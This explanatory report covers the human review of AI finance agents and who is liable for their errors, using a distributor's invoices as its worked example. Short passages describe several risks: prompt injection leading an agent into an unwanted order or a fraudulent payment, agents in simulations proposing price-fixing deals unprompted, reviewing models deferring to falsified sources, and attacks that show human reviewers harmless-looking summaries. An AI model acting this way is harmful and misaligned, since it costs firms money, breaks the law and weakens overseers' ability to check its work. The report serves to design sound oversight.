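Reviewers can also trust an agent too little. Auditors who feel that AI threatens their skills may discount good advice because it draws on AI, according to Gies College of Business (2026). A reviewer who rejects valid invoices delays suppliers' payments and wastes staff time, so the firm should count false alarms as well as missed errors.

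### What improves detection

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The distributor could show a reviewer the documents for an invoice, ask for the correct amount and account, and only then reveal the agent's answer. This takes about as long as processing the invoice by hand, so it suits large or unusual payments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* points out that this method can also backfire, because people may become attached to a wrong first answer.

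Explanations can make reviewers rely too much on an AI, but they reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. An explanation that links to the contract line with the $4,200 price lets the reviewer check the price in seconds, whereas a paragraph about why the price seems reasonable gives the reviewer nothing to check.

How a firm describes the agent's record may matter too. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the influence of biased AI advice. Stressing the risk of error worked better than giving the same figure as an accuracy rate. A firm could tell reviewers that the agent gets about 50 invoices wrong each month instead of calling it 99% accurate.

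In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference, though it was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate tenth of participants. People made fewer corrections when they had to enter the correct figure for each one they rejected, but accuracy didn't fall because the requirement also stopped some people from rejecting figures that were right. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, which is a reason not to choose a reviewer who strongly supports using the agent.

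A firm can measure its reviewers' detection rate by putting 25 invented faulty invoices into the review queue over a month and counting how many they catch. The payment program should be set to block these invoices. If the reviewers catch 20, the rate is 80%, give or take about 16 percentage points. Some of the faults should be ones that a reviewer can spot only by knowing a rule, because a test with only wrong totals would overstate the rate.

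### Which payments to review

Suppose 1% of the distributor's $10 million in monthly payments, or $100,000, is wrong. Reviewing a payment takes six minutes and catches 80% of errors. The largest 500 payments make up 70% of the value, and errors are equally common in large and small payments.

| Payments reviewed | Hours | Wrong value among them | Caught | Caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 500 | 50 | $70,000 | $56,000 | $1,120 |
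| Other 4,500 | 450 | $30,000 | $24,000 | $53 |
| All 5,000 | 500 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $160 |

Reviewers catch $56,000 in the first 50 hours of a full review and about $53 an hour in the last 450. The average over all 500 hours, $160 an hour, hides this difference and makes a full review look like a good investment.

At a wage of $40 an hour, those last 450 hours cost $18,000 and catch $24,000, a net gain of $6,000. That small gain depends on reviewers staying as accurate over 5,000 payments as over 500. If a full review lowered their detection rate from 80% to 74%, it would catch $74,000, which is $18,000 more than reviewing only the largest 500 and just enough to cover the extra wages. At 56%, it would catch no more than the shorter review.

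The type of error matters even more. If reviewers caught only 31% of errors, as Beck and colleagues' participants did when the error involved a rule, reviewing the smaller payments would catch about $21 an hour, well below the wage. Reviewing the largest 500 would still catch $434 an hour. The calculation also counts every dollar caught as saved, although the firm could recover some overcharges later by asking the supplier for a credit.

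### Whether review cancels the savings

Sceptics argue that an agent that needs checking saves nothing, and for the distributor a full review does take longer than the 417 hours of clerical work the agent replaces. Oversight can also be expensive outside invoicing. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and computing 20% to 25%.

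The letter's author, who works for the database company MongoDB, replies that firms should use human judgement where it changes the outcome. The distributor could do this by reviewing the largest 500 payments and a random 200 of the rest. That would take 70 hours and still save 347 hours a month, worth about $13,900 at $40 an hour.

But the firm would miss about $22,900 of wrong payments that a full review would catch if reviewers could sustain an 80% detection rate. Concentrating the review is a good choice only if cheaper checks catch a fair share of those errors. Many of these checks should, and a three-way match costs almost nothing per invoice. If the cheaper checks don't catch enough errors, the sceptics are right about this agent, and the firm should keep its clerks on the job.

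### Why small payments still need random checks

If the distributor reviews only its largest payments, anyone who learns the cut-off can submit false invoices below it. Ten invoices for $1,900 each would bring in as much as one for $19,000, and nobody would review any of the ten.

Suppose the firm checks 200 of its 4,500 smaller payments at random each month, which takes 20 hours. Each false invoice has a 4.4% chance of selection and, with 80% detection, about a 3.6% chance of being caught. If a fraudster gets ten paid every month, the chance that the firm catches at least one is

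1 − (1 − 0.036)¹⁰ ≈ 30% in the first month

and about 89% within six months. By then the firm may have lost $114,000, so random checks aren't enough on their own. Software should also add up payments by supplier and by bank account. It would then show $19,000 going to one account, more than the average payment among the largest 500, and a person would review it.

Random checks also test the assumption that small payments are no more error-prone than large ones. If the sample showed that 2% of the value of small payments was wrong instead of 1%, an hour of reviewing them would catch $107 in errors instead of $53, and the firm should check more of them. The sample has to be random for this to work, and the agent shouldn't be able to choose it or learn which payments are in it. A sample of 200 with no errors is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 1.5% (see the calculation in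 the section on authority).

Data on fraud by employees and managers are consistent with using this mixture of checks. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. Median losses were 55% lower in organisations with management review, 53% lower with active data monitoring and 50% lower with surprise audits, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. These are correlations, and organisations that hold surprise audits probably differ in other ways too.

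Tips exposed 43% of the frauds covered in Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and more than half of those tips came from employees. A firm that replaces most of its accounts clerks with an agent also loses people who might have noticed and reported something odd.

### A second AI as reviewer

A second model can read all 5,000 invoices without getting tired, probably for far less than $40 an hour. But it may make the same mistakes as the first model, as Anthropic's AI shop supervisor did.

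An AI reviewer may also defer to other sources, much as people do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports a pilot test in which AI agents responded differently to false findings depending on who had supposedly supplied them. The reviewing model should therefore get the invoice, order and warehouse count without the first agent's conclusion or a note that a manager has already agreed.

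The safest use of a second model is to choose which payments people review. Suppose it flags 5% of the distributor's smaller payments, or 225 a month, and these contain half of the dollar value in error. A person who detects 80% of the errors in them would catch $12,000 in 22.5 hours, or $533 an hour. If the flags were no better than chance, the person would catch $53 an hour, the same as from reviewing small payments at random. The firm can test the flags by comparing the errors found in flagged payments with those in its random sample. It should keep drawing that sample from the payments the model passed, because reviewing only flagged payments would not show what the model missed.

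The second model should be able to hold a payment but not release one. A wrong hold wastes a few minutes and may incur a late fee, while a wrong release may lose the firm the whole payment. People should also read the documents behind a flag instead of the model's summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate attacks that present harmless-looking summaries to human reviewers.

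Some decisions should stay with a person however good the models become at routine checking. ITWeb's examples include transactions with related parties (such as a company the owner's family controls), tax treatment, large write-offs and dealings with new customers or suppliers. In many of these cases, a reviewer can't judge from the invoice alone, because the answer depends on facts outside the firm's records or on an estimate somebody has to defend. A person should also set the second model's instructions and decide when a disputed payment can go ahead.

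### Keeping reviewers able to review

Reviewers can lose the skills they need to check an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this concern to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that this decline can go unnoticed for a long time before it causes a failure.

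In accounting, the greater danger may be that new staff never learn the skills. People usually learn to spot wrong entries by preparing thousands of correct ones, and agents are taking over that work first. If junior staff already accept output that the software marks as uncertain, reviewing alone may not teach them to question it. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* raises the question of how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

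Direct evidence of skill loss among accountants is still scarce. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation lowers auditors' motivation and then their judgement, but they only propose two experiments and report no results. *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* reports a related and mildly reassuring finding that accounting students did worse when they divided work with a colleague than with technology.

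Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills through practice. Their paper argues a position and doesn't test these measures together, but they should take little time. For practice, the distributor could have its reviewers process 100 randomly chosen invoices a month from scratch, without seeing the agent's version. At five minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours. Comparing the two sets of answers would also show where the agent goes wrong and whether the reviewers can still do the job without it.

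## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Even good reviewers miss some mistakes, and the loss usually falls first on the firm that used the agent. Whether the firm can pass the loss on depends on the kind of mistake, such as misstating the accounts, ordering goods nobody wanted or paying a thief. Most of the law that applies is older than AI agents, and courts have decided very few cases about them.

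### Misstated accounts

Suppose the distributor is a listed US company, and its agent records $900,000 of repairs as new equipment. Repairs reduce profit at once, but firms spread the cost of equipment over several years, so the distributor reports too much profit.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the chief executive and the finance chief answer for this. Section 302 requires them to certify every annual and quarterly report (official text, govinfo). They must state that the accounts are fair as far as they know, that they are responsible for internal controls, and that they evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days (copy on FindLaw). Their responsibility for controls isn't limited to what they know, so a finance chief who didn't know about the misclassified repairs may have certified the accounts honestly but still had a duty to maintain controls over them.

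Criminal penalties apply only to officers who knowingly certify a false report, but a finance chief could still lose a bonus because of an agent's mistake. Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives earned on results the company later had to restate, even if the executives did nothing wrong.

Section 404 also requires management to assess internal controls every year, as OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262* sets out. An outside auditor then gives its own opinion on the controls, although FindLaw's *Management assessment of internal controls* shows that smaller listed companies are exempt from this step. The auditor answers for the quality of its audit, and management for the accounts. Neither section applies to most private companies, but their lenders may ask for similar assurances.

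A firm can't transfer these duties to its software supplier. Kenneth Paqvalén, the finance chief of Aptitude Software, told CFO Upside that if AI produced a wrong number, his name, not the supplier's, would still be on the financial statements.

Officers must also state whether internal controls changed significantly after they evaluated them, according to the govinfo text of the Act. A vendor replacing the model that reconciles the bank account might count as a significant change, but the Act doesn't mention software updates. The officers may not know about the replacement, so the firm's contract should require the vendor to give notice.

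### The evidence an agent has to leave

The most detailed guidance on agent-run controls comes from COSO, a group of five US accounting and finance bodies whose framework many listed companies use to assess their controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) ties the amount of evidence a firm needs to whether management relies on the AI. Management relies on an agent if it approves the agent's matches after looking only at the agent's output. If an employee redoes all or a sample of the matches and records the result, management isn't relying on the agent. A firm that skips this check to save time therefore has to keep better records of what the agent did.

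For one entry that the agent posted at night, the record might look like this:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The controller let the agent post entries under $1,000, and a second manager approved that limit |
| Which version ran? | The model version, settings and instructions in use at 2:14 a.m. on 30 June |
| What did it see? | The bank line, the invoice and every other file it opened, as they stood at that moment |
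| What did it do? | Each tool call, the final entry and any confidence score |
| Who reviewed it? | The accountant's name, what she compared and what she decided |

The system has to save this record when the agent acts. An auditor can test rule-based software by running the same invoice through it again, but an agent may give a different answer the second time, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model it used by then.

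Even a complete log of an agent's actions won't show what it failed to do. COSO describes an AI process that recorded accruals by following the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. Staff found the gap only when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, and the firm had to adjust its accounts the following month. The firm then added an alert for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the accrual rules at every close.

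COSO also supports the rule that whoever sets up an agent shouldn't approve its results, but small teams will find this difficult. Garner Health, which has nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting and uses Claude for work from bank reconciliations to the monthly close, its finance chief told CFO Upside. If the only accountant who understands the agent also approves its entries, a firm could ask its outside bookkeeper to approve them instead.

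Nobody has settled how many errors amount to a failed control. COSO's guidance suggests that firms may need to set acceptable ranges for accuracy and other measures, because an agent will never be right every time. The distributor might accept errors in 0.2% of entries, but an auditor would still ask whether those errors could add up to a misstatement that matters to investors. KPMG (2026) distinguishes that guidance from COSO's formal framework, which carries more authority.

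### How audit regulators have responded

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB (2024) found that audit firms and companies made limited but fast-changing use of generative AI. Existing standards still largely govern AI tools in auditing, according to CalCPA, California's accountancy society. When the board asked for public comments on its priorities in 2026, dozens of replies put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). In November the board created a Super Intelligence Unit among its five enforcement teams, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn's *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (2026). The unit may bring cases, but it doesn't tell firms what evidence to keep.

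The American Institute of CPAs, the main US accountants' body, issued more practical guidance for auditors in October. It advises them to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other departments (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). A firm should therefore expect its auditor to ask for a list of its agents.

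The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has issued guidance on auditors' own use of AI. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable. One example in FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is also relevant to companies that run their own finance agents, though the guidance isn't written for them. In the example, an auditor's AI tool checks a company's controls one at a time and misses a weakness that several of them share, so it rates the controls too highly. At the distributor, the shared weakness might be one login used by three agents.

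Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that the international auditing standards board has proposed a new definition of audit evidence for digital records. The board's November guide to AI tools adds no new requirements.

### An order nobody wanted

Suppose a manager at a distributor asks for 2,000 hinges at $3 each, but the agent orders 20,000 and the supplier accepts. The distributor is probably bound by the $60,000 order, even though none of its employees saw it.

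Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can act without a person reviewing each action. Section 14 allows two such agents to form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what terms they agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also bars anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the party the contract would bind.

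If the distributor refuses the hinges, it may owe less than the full $60,000. Under US sales law, a supplier that properly resells them for $54,000 and spends $1,000 doing so can generally claim the $6,000 difference plus the $1,000. A supplier with enough hinges for both buyers could have made the second sale anyway, so it may be able to claim its lost profit on the first order instead.

The distributor could argue that the order was a mistake. A US court is more likely to agree if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, for instance because the distributor had never bought more than 2,000 hinges. UETA sometimes lets a person undo an error made while dealing with another party's software, but it doesn't give a firm the same right when its own software makes the error.

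In 2017, software on the Quoine trading platform exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract with the trader, B2C2. Because only programs had traded, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, and found that he hadn't known the other side was making a mistake. That test is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because no programmer wrote the prices it chooses.

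Firms may also have to pay for false statements by their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although another page of the airline's website said otherwise. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. A Canadian small-claims tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned careless misinformation rather than the making of a contract. Still, the same argument would probably fail for a firm whose sales agent promises a discount.

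Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent follows hidden instructions. If the supplier planted text that made the agent order 20,000 hinges, the distributor could try to cancel the contract for fraud. If a stranger planted it and the supplier acted honestly, a court would have to decide whether the order was the distributor's act. UETA's drafters expected that software might one day act autonomously and left courts to interpret the law accordingly.

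A firm can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with suppliers that orders above $5,000 are binding only when a named employee confirms them. An internal limit protects the firm much less if the supplier doesn't know about it.

### Agreements to fix prices

A firm can't enforce a contract to fix prices and may face penalties for making one. In the US, the Sherman Act bans such agreements, and the Clayton Act lets customers who overpay because of them sue for three times their loss, so a $100,000 overcharge could cost the firm $300,000. Using software to carry out the agreement is no defence. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with rivals and using pricing software to do it.

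Topkins had made the agreement himself, whereas the agents in the vending simulations described earlier proposed price agreements without anyone asking them to. It isn't clear how US courts would treat that. A written deal between two firms' agents would be strong evidence of an agreement in a civil case, but a criminal conviction normally requires proof of intent, which is hard to show if nobody at either firm knew. Once a manager has read the agent's emails and let it continue, the firm can no longer claim ignorance.

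### Money paid to a fraudster

When a thief receives the distributor's money, the first legal question is who ordered the payment. If a thief steals the distributor's bank login and sends $40,000, the payment is unauthorised. But if the distributor's own agent sends the money in response to a fraudulent email, the payment is probably authorised, because the distributor gave the agent the power to pay. The fraud may entitle the distributor to recover the money from the thief, but it doesn't usually make the bank responsible.

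In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers most business bank transfers. A bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment unless it had agreed on a reasonable security procedure with the customer and followed it in good faith. Even then, the customer is owed a refund if it can prove that the thief didn't get in through its staff, its systems or information it controlled. A firm that left a working bank key in a shared folder would find that very hard to prove.

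Under this rule, the bank can usually treat a payment as the firm's own if the agent used a valid login and passed the agreed security checks. Prompt injection therefore matters less for the bank, even though the firm could argue that an agent following a stranger's hidden instructions had no authority to pay.

A written limit at the bank can change the result, because Article 4A also requires the bank to follow a customer's written restrictions on which payments it accepts, with some exceptions. If the distributor tells its bank in writing to reject any payment over $5,000 from the agent's login and the bank lets a $40,000 payment through, the distributor has a much better claim. A limit inside the distributor's own software doesn't have this effect.

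The bank that receives the money seldom has to pay either. Studco, a maker of metal building products, sent about $559,000 to a fraudster's account in 2018 after receiving an email with false bank details for a supplier. The name on the payments didn't match the account, and the receiving credit union's software had produced warnings that nobody read. A trial court ordered the credit union to pay, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 2025 because the credit union hadn't actually known about the mismatch.

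The firm usually still owes its real supplier, though it may be able to dispute this if the supplier's carelessness let the thief in. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer paid $736,225 to thieves who had broken into the seller's email. A federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to consider which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. The distributor's log would matter in such a case because it would show whether anyone called the supplier on a known number.

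Consumers have more protection than most businesses. US federal law limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days, but it doesn't generally cover payments that a fraudster persuaded the consumer to make. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund many victims of such fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The UK scheme also covers businesses with fewer than ten employees and low turnover, so the furniture maker might qualify if it were British, but the distributor would be far too big.

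For business credit cards, US law normally limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to accept more. The limit may not help when an agent misuses a card the firm gave it, because the issuer can argue that the use was authorised.

### What vendors and insurers will pay

Software contracts usually prevent a firm from recovering most of its loss from the company that supplied the faulty agent, by capping the supplier's liability and excluding indirect losses such as missed sales. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If the distributor pays $2,000 a month for its agent, a similar cap would be $24,000, less than a third of the $75,000 exposure calculated earlier. To recover even that much, the firm would have to prove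 that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult if the contract didn't guarantee correct output.

Large customers can negotiate their contracts. For the distributor, a higher liability cap for unauthorised payments, notice of model changes and access to the logs after an incident would be worth more than a general promise of accuracy. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation under them, so the distributor couldn't use them to recover its stolen money.

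Whether insurance covers a loss depends on the exact wording of the policy, and US courts have disagreed about very similar frauds. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the oil company Apache's computer-fraud insurance didn't cover about $2.4 million lost to a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details. Apache had called to verify the request, but used the phone number on the fraudster's letter. Two years later another appeals court found that American Tooling Center's policy did cover a loss of about $834,000 from a similar fraud. Many insurers now sell separate cover for payments induced by fraud, often with a much lower limit than the rest of the policy.

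Some insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These apply to injury, property damage and advertising claims, so they wouldn't affect claims for stolen cash. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for directors' liability policies that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI, and could therefore affect claims over misstated accounts. A firm should ask its insurer in writing whether a payment made by a deceived agent counts as one made by a deceived employee.

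### The EU AI Act and financial supervisors

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include judging the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and making several kinds of decisions about employees. Bookkeeping, matching invoices, paying suppliers, ordering stock, planning budgets and most other corporate finance tasks aren't high-risk in themselves.

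A finance agent can easily end up working in these areas. The credit rule doesn't apply when the distributor's agent decides whether a limited company may pay in 30 days, but if the customer is a self-employed carpenter, the agent is judging a person's credit and may be high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants, or assigns shifts according to workers' behaviour, may also be high-risk. Mona, the agent that hired baristas for the café in Stockholm, did this kind of work.

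The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Separately, since August 2026 providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty covers an agent that negotiates with a supplier's staff by email.

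Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing duties to AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's examination priorities, published in October 2026, include checking whether financial firms' use of AI matches what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. These examinations cover firms such as investment advisers rather than ordinary distributors, but any listed company can get into trouble for misleading investors about its controls.

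A toolkit from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, offers useful wording for such statements. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, the toolkit separates systems that act only after a person approves from those that act unless a person objects. If the distributor's agent sends payments at 5 p.m. unless somebody stops it, the firm shouldn't tell investors, its bank or its insurer that a person approves every payment.
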